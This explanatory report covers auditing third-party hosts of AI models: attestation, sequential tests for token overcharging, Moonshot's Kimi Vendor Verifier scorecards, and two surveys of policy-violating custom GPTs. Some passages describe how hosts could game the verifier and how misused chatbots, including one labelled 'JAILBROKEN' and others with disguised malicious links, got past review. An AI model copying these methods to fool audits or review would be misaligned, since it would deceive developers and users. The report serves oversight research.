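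The main obstacle to attestation is that the host has to agree to it. The host needs suitable chips, software that outsiders can inspect, and an incentive, which a developer could provide by requiring attestation in the licence or ranking attested hosts higher. An intermediary can also prevent a customer from verifying the host directly. If the homework helper's owner buys through a router, the router makes the protected connection, and he has to trust that it sent his questions to the right host.

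Attestation also relies on the chips being secure, which is a more serious worry here than usual. Normally a customer uses it to protect data from a cloud company, and the designers can leave some attacks aside. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, assumes that the processor and graphics chip are trustworthy and excludes physical tampering. But a dishonest host may own the machine and have plenty of time to tamper with it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of these technologies, cites two 2026 papers on physical attacks that intercept a computer's memory, one of which describes its method as low-cost. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to confirm that a protected machine is running in a data centre. This would help most when a separate company runs the building and keeps the host's staff away from the hardware.

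### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The tests above fix the number of requests before the audit begins. Research on overcharging, a different kind of cheating, offers a way to stop an audit early. Hosts usually charge by the token, and a given text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a host can overcharge by reporting more tokens for the same text than the model produced.

To detect this, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, weighed the evidence after every answer. Let Eᵢ be the number of tokens the host reports for answer i, minus an estimate of the average number the model would use for that text. The auditor keeps a running total that starts at M₀ = 1 and updates it with

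Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ)

where λ is a small number that controls how strongly each answer counts. The auditor flags the host as soon as M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. At 5%, that is 20.

The auditor is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting part of it that the host has overcharged. If the host is honest, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most one in twenty, provided λ is small enough that the total can't go negative. The auditor can therefore check the total after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. With an ordinary 5% test, checking after every answer and stopping at the first bad result would give an honest host many chances to fail.

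For one small Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a host added three tokens to every answer, each answer would multiply M by about 1.21, and M would pass 20 at the sixteenth answer. If it added only one token, this would take 45 answers. Real audits are noisier, but the test detected simulated dishonest hosts after fewer than about 70 answers. It flagged none of three simulated honest hosts in 150 audits of each. The researchers used small models and two patterns of overcharging, and they didn't test any real host. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which the model's developer has.

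This test can also use old bills. If customers saved their token counts before the host knew about the audit, the host can't avoid detection by serving the right model now. A developer could ask the homework helper's owner for last year's records and check those.

The same idea could shorten a conduct audit. The developer could give each app a score of 1, multiply it by 4 whenever the app mishandles a risky question and by 0.97 whenever it handles one properly, and flag the app if its score passes 20. These multipliers come from comparing a failure rate of 4% with a tolerated rate of 1%. An app that mishandled one question in five would be flagged after about 15 questions on average, compared with 200 in the fixed test. Most apps comply and would still get the full set, so the total saving would be modest, but the developer would find the worst apps much sooner.

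### What a flag on a real host means

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 live endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and states that the team didn't share the results with the company before publication.

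A flag means that the answers differ. The cause could be a cheaper model, an undisclosed quantised copy or a faulty setting, so the flags do not show that a third of hosts were cheating. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would alter the answers, so customers of the others had little way of knowing the cause. The sample was also small, covered one family of models, and is now two years old.

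In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a riskier part of the market, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the three services they audited. The researchers chose those three from 17, partly for their popularity, and don't generalise to the other 14. They also say that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and doesn't show what the operator intended.

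Estimating how often hosts cheat would require a random sample of hosts, repeated tests over time and a way to confirm flagged cases, such as inspecting the servers. The laboratory experiments can't provide this estimate because the researchers chose how many endpoints would be dishonest.

Passing any of these tests is also evidence only that the host is serving the right model. Even with a signed report that the weights are right, the developer would still have to check the homework helper's behavior separately.

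## Scorecards that model makers publish for their hosts

A developer that publishes its model's weights may get the blame when a host runs them badly. Suppose the homework helper's owner uses Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, through the cheapest host. His app has a calculator that the model should use for every sum. If the host has set the model up wrongly, it may answer without the calculator and get sums wrong, and the owner may blame Kimi K2 instead of the host.

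Moonshot AI began scoring hosts in 2025 to deal with this problem. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reported large differences between hosts in how well the model used tools. The company thought customers compared hosts on price and speed and overlooked accuracy, which is harder to see. An outside test, Zhu Liang's *Kimi K2 Provider Evaluation* (2025), had already compared seven platforms soon after K2's release and found that speed, quality and consistency all varied. But it used only one writing task and one coding task, which is too few to rank hosts.

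### How the verifier scores a host

Moonshot sends the same requests to each host and to its own service, the reference deployment. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools the model may use, such as a calculator. A *tool call* is the model's request to run one of these tools. The verifier compares the host's copy with the reference deployment on when it calls a tool and whether the call has a valid format. Unlike the statistical tests for substitution, it doesn't try to identify which weights the host is running.

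The first measure is *trigger similarity*. If the host's copy and Moonshot's service both call a tool on the same request, that request is a true positive (TP). If only the host's copy does, it is a false positive (FP), and if only Moonshot's service does, it is a false negative (FN). The score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

FLock-io's version of the tool, *Vendor Verifier*, includes a worked example that compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kimi. Both models called a tool on 510 requests, only GPT-4o did on 475, and only Kimi did on 173. Kimi called a tool on about 52% of the requests where GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o called one on about 75% of the requests where Kimi did. GPT-4o's F1 score is 1,020/1,668, or 0.61.

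For a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot treats a score of about 73% as acceptable, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test for another testing toolkit. GPT-4o would miss that threshold by 12 points, but it was compared with an earlier Kimi model, K2-0905, for which Moonshot apparently set the threshold at 80%. GPT-4o fails at either threshold, as a different company's model should. The example doesn't show whether the test would catch a quantised copy of Kimi, which would behave much more like the original.

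Even the right model is unlikely to score 100%, because Kimi sometimes makes a different choice when it gets the same request again. When Moonshot ran the test on its own service several times, the average score was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. Moonshot set the 80% threshold to allow for this variation. With 4,000 requests, chance would usually move a score in this range by about a percentage point, so a host that scored 79% might deserve to pass.

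The second measure, *schema accuracy*, is the share of a host's tool calls that fit the format declared for the tool. If the calculator expects two numbers, a call that sends "three sevenths" in words fails, but a call with two numbers that aren't the ones in the child's question passes, because neither measure checks the content. EvalScope keeps Moonshot's original calls in its copy of the data so that somebody could add a content check later.

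### What the hosts scored

Moonshot tested hosts of K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025, allowing answers of up to 64,000 tokens. The results below are from Moonshot's other table, which apparently covers K2-0905. For comparison, the first row shows an earlier run on Moonshot's own service.

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
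| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 925 | 72.44% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |

Groq and Nebius both fell below 80% on trigger similarity, with 69.52% and 50.60%. Groq's result shows why two measures are useful, because every tool call it made was valid but it didn't always call tools when Moonshot's service did. An app using Groq would have received only valid requests to its calculator, but the model might have done some calculations without calling it.

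Nebius's copy of Kimi matched Moonshot's service less well than GPT-4o did. The copy called tools about half as often as Moonshot's service. If Moonshot's service made the same 1,286 calls in this comparison, Nebius's score of 50.6% means about 490 of its 644 calls matched. The copy was therefore usually right when it called a tool, but it missed roughly 800 of the calls it should have made.

A fault in how a host prepares the text for the right model can produce the same pattern.

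Moonshot also tested AtlasCloud and Together AI through an intermediary, OpenRouter, rather than directly. If OpenRouter had altered the requests, that would have lowered the hosts' scores.

### A low score from honest software faults

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM, open-source software that hosts use to run models. The weights were genuine, but 4,000 requests produced only 248 tool calls, of which 218 were valid. The engineer traced the missing calls to three faults.

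The first was in the *chat template*, the code that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. That text should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template declares, and Kimi's template hadn't declared the one that adds the marker. Without the marker, the model carried on the conversation in plain text instead of replying. The homework helper might have received the rest of the child's question instead of an answer.

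The second fault affected earlier messages that contained a tool call but no text. vLLM changed how it stored the empty text, and the template then inserted stray code into the conversation. The third fault involved the labels that identify tool calls. If an earlier message used a label in the wrong format, the model sometimes copied that format, and vLLM discarded the new call because it couldn't parse the label. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting old labels before passing them to the model.

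Moonshot repaired the template files it had published, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. On the next run, trigger similarity was 83.57%, about what Moonshot's service gets when compared with itself. Valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 according to the results table, or to 971 according to the text.

Schema accuracy fell from 88% before the repair to 76% afterwards, because the repaired system attempted more than five times as many calls and got 318 of them wrong. Some of these errors were calls to a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from naming any tool that isn't included in the request. vLLM had no such component, though the Kimi team was helping to add one.

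AtlasCloud and Together AI, which had schema accuracy of about 72%, may have been running the standard software without an Enforcer, though their scores alone can't confirm this. Publishing the scores was still useful because, whatever the cause, their customers got more broken calls than Moonshot's did. But a developer that treated such a score as proof of cheating could punish a host for a fault in the developer's own files, or for lacking a component the developer had never released.

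Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* claims more broadly that most quality problems come from the software that prepares requests and reads answers, rather than from quantisation. Baseten is a host, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation does fit the vLLM case. Hosts also have less to gain from quantising Moonshot's newer models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, its 2026 model, already compressed to about 4 bits each.

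### The 2026 version

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users of K2 Thinking had kept reporting strange benchmark scores. Many of these came from incorrect settings, such as temperature, so Moonshot made its own service enforce the right ones. It then found further differences between its service and other hosts', and concluded that they were widespread.

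The new verifier has six checks.

| Check | Faults it looks for | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Failure to enforce the required temperature and similar settings | A host must pass every test before going on |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, a maths exam | Memory bugs and damage from quantisation that only long answers expose | 98.4, averaged over 32 attempts |
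| Tool calling | The two K2 measures | Results published for comparison |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in long programming tasks | Not released, because it needs a special test environment |

Moonshot's announcement gives these reference scores but no pass marks, so a host that scores 96 on the maths exam can't tell whether it has failed. The full set took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. A large host can do that before a launch, but the homework helper's owner can't do it every time he compares prices.

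Moonshot also promised hosts early access to new models so that they could find faults before customers did. It kept this promise with K3. According to vLLM (2026), partners approved by Moonshot and the vLLM team were testing their systems before the weights came out in July. Baseten, one of the hosts with early access, passed the verifier early on, then reran it while making its service faster, to check that the changes hadn't made its answers worse.

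DigitalOcean, another host, failed 30 of the tests on its first attempt at K3. It traced 26 of the failures to one feature it hadn't built, which lets an app give the model new tools partway through a conversation. Tools added this way had never worked, and customers would have received no error message. If the homework helper had switched on a graphing tool when a lesson reached geometry, the model couldn't have used it. DigitalOcean fixed this and other faults and reported that it then passed every test in the set Moonshot had given it to reproduce the failures.

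One of DigitalOcean's faults was that it rejected any request with a temperature other than 1. K2 hosts are supposed to reject wrong settings, and EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* treats a rejection as a pass. But Moonshot told DigitalOcean that a K3 host must accept any temperature from 0 to 1, because K3 runs at 1 whatever the customer asks for. A host that followed the K2 rule would therefore fail the K3 check, so the developer has to state clearly which rules apply to which model.

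Moonshot also promised a public ranking of hosts. DigitalOcean mentioned a ranking in July 2026 but cited no scores from it. For K3, customers mostly have to rely on hosts' own announcements that they passed, and a host that failed has no reason to announce it.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran a similar comparison of hosts for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It ran the 2025 AIME maths exam 32 times on each host and published the spread of scores (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). According to ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, AWS Bedrock and Google's cloud both scored about 10% below the leading hosts on that exam. Bedrock was also 6.3 points behind on a set of hard science questions and 4.9% behind on following instructions.

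A different host came first on each of the three tests, so a customer who chose by maths score might have got a mediocre host for science. ndurner adds that the hosts' scores later improved, perhaps because some of them found and fixed faults, as the engineer did with vLLM.

Artificial Analysis doesn't sell gpt-oss, so it has less reason than Moonshot to favour a particular host. Its method also works with any open model, as does FLock-io's tool, which can compare a host with any recorded baseline. Another developer could reuse most of Moonshot's design for a scorecard, but it would need its own requests and pass mark.

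### Could a host game the score?

A host could recognise some of the tests. According to EvalScope, Moonshot has published 2,000 of its test requests for K2 Thinking, half of the full set, along with a record of how its own service responded. The settings check is even easier to spot because all 55 of EvalScope's probes contain the same short message asking the model to say "OK".

Moonshot keeps half of its test requests private, which makes it riskier for a host to treat the published half specially. An honest host should score about the same on both halves, so a higher score on the published half would suggest that the host recognises those requests. With 2,000 requests in each half, a gap of more than about three points would be hard to attribute to chance. Customers can't check for this gap themselves because Moonshot's table gives only one score per host. The protection also weakens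 over time, because a host receives the private requests whenever Moonshot tests it and could keep a copy.

DigitalOcean considered a subtler way to raise its score, which was to force K3 to call a tool every time. K3 sometimes produced malformed tool calls when it could choose whether to call a tool, but not when the host forced it to call one. Forcing every call would have improved DigitalOcean's result because the model was always supposed to use a tool in that set of tests. The company rejected the idea because in real conversations the model would have called tools when it shouldn't, perhaps using the calculator when a child said "thanks".

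Trigger similarity penalizes a host that calls a tool on every request. Moonshot's service called one on only about a third of the 4,000 K2-0905 requests, so such a host would score about 49%. The K3 tests that DigitalOcean describes need more requests for which the right response is not to call a tool.

None of the accounts from Moonshot and its hosts describes a confirmed case of a host gaming the verifier, but commenters in a Hacker News thread started by Alifatisk worried that hosts could recognise the tests. DigitalOcean's account is evidence that hosts have an opportunity to game the verifier, though DigitalOcean turned it down. A host that took the opportunity would be unlikely to publicise it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that hosts behave well.

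It is also unclear how far improvements carry over to tasks outside the test. The first vLLM fault spoiled any conversation, with or without tools, so repairing it should have helped ordinary customers too. But the engineer measured the improvement only by rerunning the verifier. A developer could get better evidence by testing hosts before and after a repair with a new set of requests or an unrelated test of tool use.

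### What a bad score costs

The scorecard's only sanction is damage to the host's reputation. Moonshot can publish a low score and hope that customers leave, but this works only if they look at the table. The homework helper's owner probably wouldn't, though the intermediary that routes his requests might. In the Hacker News thread, a gateway operator said it had dropped hosts from its list. A host would lose far more business that way than if one tutor left.

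Reputation may also work poorly on the largest companies. A commenter in the same thread claimed that faults in AWS Bedrock made 20% to 30% of Kimi's attempted tool calls end silently. Nobody has verified this. Even if it is true, a customer who uses Bedrock for everything else may stay, because switching hosts would be more trouble than tolerating the faults.

Moonshot's K3 licence gave it more power over large hosts. The K2 licence only required big businesses to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. Interconnected confirms that this requirement is new. It doesn't apply to businesses that only relay requests to a host, which exempts most intermediaries.

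The licence sets no quality standard, but Moonshot could write one into the private agreements, with a deadline for fixing problems and termination for any host that misses it. The licence also refers to "certified inference partners" without explaining how a host becomes certified or loses the title. If certification depended on passing the verifier, Moonshot could withdraw it from a host that repeatedly failed. That penalty would be harsher than a poor score but milder than losing the model.

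### Moonshot as judge and competitor

Moonshot sells access to its own models, so the hosts it grades are its competitors. When K3 came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. If sellers charge the same price, a customer who cares about accuracy has good reason to consult the scorecard. The scorecard treats Moonshot's service as correct, so a host would lose points whenever its copy made a better decision than Moonshot's about when to use a tool.

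Moonshot also uses the results in its marketing. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) tells customers the scorecard will help them choose a host. It cites Andon Labs, an outside tester, as confirming that Moonshot's own service is much better at tool calls, and links to that service.

The partnerships create a second conflict. The host umans.ai, which offered K3 on the day of its release without a deal with Moonshot, says in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that partner hosts get early access and share revenue with Moonshot. If so, Moonshot earns more when customers choose a partner, and it also decides which hosts get extra time to prepare for its tests. Together AI, which has announced a partnership with Moonshot, advertises its K3 service as "validated by Moonshot". The homework helper's owner could easily read too much into that phrase. Validating the model's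 output wouldn't have prevented the leak that led OpenRouter to remove Together AI.

Moonshot has reasons to score hosts fairly. It wants K3 to work well wherever people try it, because a customer who blames the model for a host's mistake may never come back. It also fixed its own template when the vLLM engineer found the fault, and it has published half of the test, so a host can rerun that half and dispute the result. Hosts can't rerun the hidden half, but Moonshot could give those requests to an independent tester, who would run them on every service, including Moonshot's, and publish the scores.

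## Surveys of custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store

Moonshot's scorecard compares hosts that are all trying to run the same model in the same way. The chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store also share one company's models, but their operators set them up for very different purposes, from planning holidays to playing a girlfriend. One usage policy covers them all, and OpenAI uses software and staff to review each chatbot before publishing it. This makes the store the clearest case so far of a developer trying to keep many versions of one system within its rules. Two research teams have surveyed the store, and both found chatbots that had passed this review but broke the policy.

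OpenAI introduced these chatbots, which it calls GPTs, in November 2023 and opened the store two months later. By then users had created more than three million. The homework helper's owner could have built it without writing code, by typing instructions for the model, uploading a textbook and perhaps connecting an outside service. Visitors to the store can't see those instructions, so the researchers had to rely on each chatbot's listing and its answers.

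### Testing 782 chatbots

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested custom chatbots against three rules from OpenAI's January 2024 policy. One rule banned chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", another banned compromising other people's privacy, and the third banned academic dishonesty. The researchers searched the store for words connected with each rule, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". Their software collected 821 chatbots in under 25 minutes, and 782 remained after the researchers dropped those that had no description or produced errors.

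GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, then wrote questions for each chatbot based on its title, its description and the relevant rule. The full method uses ten questions, five that ask directly for something forbidden and five that make the request as part of a story or role-play. The survey used only the five direct questions. For the homework helper, GPT-4o might have written a request for a finished essay on the French Revolution.

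Next, software typed the questions into the ChatGPT website and saved the answers, because OpenAI offers no other way to reach these chatbots automatically. OpenAI allowed a paying account 50 messages every three hours, so asking 3,910 questions from one account would take about ten days. The researchers acknowledge that this automation broke OpenAI's terms of service. An outside auditor who obeyed the terms would have to type every question by hand.

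Finally, GPT-4o marked each answer as compliant or not and gave a short reason. Writing the questions and marking the answers cost $10.06 in total, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. The researchers estimated that five minutes of a British reviewer's time would cost about $1.25.

Of the 782 chatbots, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one answer that GPT-4o marked as a violation. This failure rate was 98.0% for the romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for the academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity ones, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many of each kind the search returned. At these same rates, it would be about 57% with equal numbers of each kind, but about 45% if half had been cybersecurity chatbots and a quarter each of the others.

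The researchers ran four statistical tests of whether a chatbot's popularity, measured by its number of chats, was related to its compliance. Two found no relationship, and two found a very weak one. The chat counts may be unreliable, because *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), an earlier survey, describes growth so fast that automated scripts may have inflated the numbers. A developer that audited only the most popular chatbots would probably not find violators at a higher rate, though each violation it found might affect more people.

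### How well a language model marks answers

The rule "Don't misuse the platform to engage in academic dishonesty" is too vague for a language model to grade answers against, so Rodriguez and colleagues expanded each rule into a list of forbidden and permitted conduct. For academic dishonesty, they drew on university policies. Under their list, the homework helper may explain a concept or suggest improvements to a draft, but it may not write the essay.

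These lists are the researchers' interpretation, and the researchers concede that OpenAI makes the final judgment. The wording of a rule can change which chatbots fail. For example, OpenAI banned chatbots *dedicated* to romance, but under the expanded version a chatbot also fails for a single romantic role-play.

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which uses a language model to check records of AI agents' work, does the opposite and tells the model to apply only the policy as written. This keeps the marking closer to the developer's words. But if those words are as brief as OpenAI's, the model has to fill in the gaps, and it may do so differently for similar answers.

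To see whether people could apply the expanded rules consistently, three of the researchers independently labelled 30 questions and answers. They measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.826 on the direct questions but only 0.126 on the ones that used stories or roles. When people who know the rules can't agree on the right mark, nobody can say whether the model's mark is correct. The researchers had good reason to drop those questions, though it means the survey says little about users who disguise their requests. (In earlier trials, the disguised questions hadn't caught any chatbot that passed the direct ones.)

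One researcher then labelled 40 answers to direct questions without seeing GPT-4o's marks. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 39 of the 40, for an accuracy and F1 score of 0.975. With so few answers, its true error rate could be as high as 13%.

A single bad mark fails a chatbot, so if GPT-4o wrongly failed 2.5% of good answers, a chatbot that gave five good answers would still have a 12% chance of failing. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed, so GPT-4o probably didn't wrongly fail more than about 1.5% of their answers. It may have made more mistakes on essays and romance, where good and bad answers are harder to tell apart.

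GPT-4o wrote the questions, marked the answers and powered some of the chatbots. If a GPT-4o chatbot broke the rules by writing a student's essay, GPT-4o might also fail to flag the violation when marking the answer. A different company's model would make a better judge, and people should check a sample of its decisions in every category of rule.

Language models can also play the user, which allows longer tests than five separate questions. For *PROBE* (2026), researchers trained a small model to pose as a customer of an airline's booking assistant and look for rules the assistant broke. Many of the failures it looked for could appear only after several harmless messages about dates and destinations. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their survey could miss such failures.

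### When one bad answer fails a chatbot

Rodriguez and colleagues failed a chatbot if any of its answers violated the policy. They wanted to know whether it could produce forbidden content, not how often it did. The table shows how a chatbot's chance of failing grows with the number of questions, assuming its answers are independent.

| Share of answers that violate the policy | 5 questions | 10 questions | 50 questions |
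|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

If every chatbot in the store broke the rules on 5% of questions, and a single violation counted as non-compliance, a survey with five questions would find 23% of chatbots non-compliant, and one with ten questions would find 40%. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the survey asked each chatbot.

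About two-thirds of the academic chatbots failed, but that result could also describe very different stores. Perhaps two-thirds of the chatbots always write the essay and the rest always refuse, in which case OpenAI could remove the ones that failed. Or perhaps every chatbot writes it a fifth of the time, in which case those that passed did so by chance and OpenAI would have no particular chatbots to single out for removal. Publishing the number of bad answers from each chatbot would help to tell these cases apart.

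Rodriguez and colleagues call their 58.7% figure a lower bound because longer conversations and cleverer requests would expose more violations. That is reasonable for judging whether a chatbot can ever break a rule, but it doesn't help decide which operators to penalise.

Auditors could instead weight each violation by its severity. Suppose the homework helper writes 12 essays for children in 200 tests, while a rival app writes none but once encourages a child to hurt herself. Both fail under the one-violation rule, and a cutoff of five failures would flag only the homework helper. If an essay counts for 1 point and encouraging self-harm for 50, the homework helper gets 12 points and the rival gets 50, which is much closer to how a parent would see it.

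*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of the same store, measured how harmful chatbots' answers were by averaging three GPT-4 ratings of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Among chatbots built to violate privacy, those using OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web browsing, answered 67% of the test requests, and those using no tools answered 58%. But the answers from the chatbots with tools were less harmful, averaging 2.65 instead of 3.47. If these averages cover only answered requests and a refusal counts as zero, the chatbots with tools were slightly less harmful per request, scoring about 1.8 compared with 2.0, even though they answered more often. The study included only 50 privacy-violating chatbots.

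Severity weights require someone to decide how many essays are as bad as one dangerous answer, and an average over thousands of answers can hide a terrible one. A developer could keep the one-violation rule for the few things it forbids absolutely and use weights for everything else. It should also avoid confusing severity with certainty. The judge in *Write Once, Check Many* can give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, but a plainly worded essay might deserve a 10 for suspicion and a 1 for harm.

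### Is the model or the operator at fault?

When the homework helper writes an essay for a child, its owner may have told it to, or the model may write essays for anyone who asks. To find out which, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, without any operator's instructions. They could do this for 688 of the 782 chatbots. The table shows the results with GPT-4, which were nearly identical to those with GPT-4o.

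| | ChatGPT violates the policy | ChatGPT complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom chatbot violates the policy** | 348 | 34 |
| **Custom chatbot complies** | 14 | 292 |

Custom chatbots got the same verdict as ordinary ChatGPT 93% of the time. Of the 382 custom chatbots that failed, 348 (91%) failed on questions that ChatGPT also failed. One of the most popular academic chatbots was supposed to search and summarise documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request, as the underlying model would have done.

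Customisation made some difference. The custom chatbots failed 55.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for ChatGPT. Some of the 34 chatbots that did worse than ChatGPT may have done so by chance. If chance explains all 14 that did better and about as many of the 34, operators' instructions caused roughly 20 failures.

If OpenAI suspended all 382 operators, it would punish 348 of them for answers that its own service also gives. Suspending them would do little for students, who could get the same essay from ChatGPT, and would weaken deterrence, much as false alarms do. OpenAI could correct many of the 348 failures at once by changing the model.

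An operator can still be at fault when its chatbot fails in the same way as ChatGPT. The homework helper's owner, for example, knows that his users are children doing homework and could instruct the model to give hints instead of essays. The 14 chatbots that passed where ChatGPT failed may have had instructions like this.

Romantic chatbots are the clearest case of an operator's responsibility. OpenAI's rule prohibits chatbots dedicated to romance, so an operator who publishes a virtual girlfriend breaks it even if every answer matches ChatGPT's. ChatGPT might play along when a user asks for a declaration of love, but this doesn't break the rule because ChatGPT isn't dedicated to romance. Rodriguez and colleagues also found romantic chatbots that linked to outside companion services, which ChatGPT didn't do when asked comparable questions.

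A fair policy would penalise an operator whose deployment does clearly worse than the plain model on the same questions, over enough repetitions to rule out chance. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a chatbot that behaves worse than the original model as possibly designed for misuse. The policy would also penalise an operator for breaking a rule about something only the operator controls, such as the product's purpose, audience or age check. The developer should treat other failures as faults in its model, and could ask operators to add a safeguard while it repairs them.

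### Searching the whole store

Shen and colleagues tried to cover the whole store. Its homepage displayed only about 200 chatbots, so they searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words and repeated the search every two weeks. Between March and October 2024 they completed 16 rounds and collected 755,297 chatbots.

With four accounts, each limited to 40 prompts every three hours, the researchers would have needed more than a year and a half to ask every chatbot even one question. They looked instead for chatbots that advertised a forbidden purpose. A smaller version of GPT-4o scored each chatbot's risk in 11 forbidden scenarios, such as fraud and malware, based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. Two of the researchers then checked the 3,166 chatbots that scored above a threshold and kept only those they both considered misused.

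This left 2,051 chatbots from 1,634 operators, in ten of the scenarios. The researchers found none that sexualised children. Illegal activity was the most common scenario, with 710 chatbots, followed by fraud with 544 and economic harm, which includes gambling, with 338. Some chatbots belonged to more than one scenario.

The real number was probably higher. The researchers' threshold caught 83% of the misused chatbots in a labelled sample. Everything in that sample had a risk score of at least 0.5, so the test did not measure how many misused chatbots scored lower. This part of the search could miss a misused chatbot if its listing looked harmless.

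The researchers then tried the suggested opening questions on the 1,314 misused chatbots that had them. This produced 4,579 conversations and 28,464 recorded messages, including hidden messages between the chatbots and their tools. The chatbots often refused. Those without tools answered 77% of requests in the illegal activity scenario, 59% in fraud and 46% in hate speech. A forbidden purpose in a chatbot's listing is therefore good evidence of the operator's intent but weaker evidence of what users received.

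### How misused chatbots got through review

Many of these chatbots were barely disguised. The researchers found all 2,051 by reading text that OpenAI's reviewers could also read. The most popular one, which was advertised as a way to disguise machine-written text, had 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th in the store's writing category. One operator took four hours to publish 97 chatbots for beating AI-text detectors, a pattern that OpenAI could have caught by counting the chatbots published by each account.

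Some operators were more careful and connected their chatbots to outside services that could supply material OpenAI's model might have refused to produce. In the illegal activity scenario, chatbots using such services answered every test request. But only 22 chatbots in the whole study used an outside service without also using built-in tools, so the result could easily change with a larger sample.

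Shen and colleagues checked the web addresses attached to chatbots against security companies' lists and found 50 malicious addresses, connected to 446 chatbots. Most of these chatbots posed as ordinary services, such as trading platforms. Three operators listed an address that looked harmless but redirected visitors to a malicious one. A reviewer who only talked to the chatbot would have missed this, but a routine scan that followed the redirects would have caught it.

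Neither survey measures how often the review works, because outsiders don't know how many chatbots OpenAI turned away. Researchers could test the review directly by deliberately submitting chatbots that break the rules, as researchers have done with voice apps in Amazon's Alexa store.

### What OpenAI did when researchers reported violations

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of the 1,804 misused chatbots they had found by then. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest wave of removals the researchers recorded, and others disappeared gradually afterwards. Many had been in the store for months. The researchers reported another 247 in November and were still waiting for a response when they submitted the paper.

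Five operators created a new misused chatbot after an old one was removed. One of them brought back a chatbot under the same name without the word "JAILBROKEN".

Rodriguez and colleagues had less success. They emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time. The researchers thought this was impractical for hundreds of chatbots. Over the next two weeks, seven of the chatbots they had reported disappeared.

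The difference may reflect how serious the violations were, since a phishing site is more urgent than an essay. It may also reflect the attribution problem, because removing a chatbot for something ChatGPT also does would achieve little. OpenAI's public form was much better suited to a single complaint, such as a parent's about the homework helper, than to an auditor's 459 complaints.

### Why the two figures can't be compared

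One survey found violations in 58.7% of its chatbots, and the other found misuse in 0.27%. The figures differ so much because the researchers counted different things.

| | Rodriguez and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots examined | 782, from searches linked to three rules | 755,297, from searches for common words |
| Evidence | Answers to five questions | Name, description and suggested opening questions |
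| What counts as a violation | One bad answer, according to GPT-4o | A forbidden purpose, according to two people |
| Result | 459 (58.7%) | 2,051 (0.27%) |

Neither figure is the share of the store's chatbots that broke OpenAI's policy. Rodriguez and colleagues searched where they expected violations, so their percentage doesn't apply to travel planners and recipe writers. Shen and colleagues searched broadly but mostly counted operators who openly stated what they were doing. A homework helper that wrote essays on request but had an innocent description could fail the first survey and pass the second.

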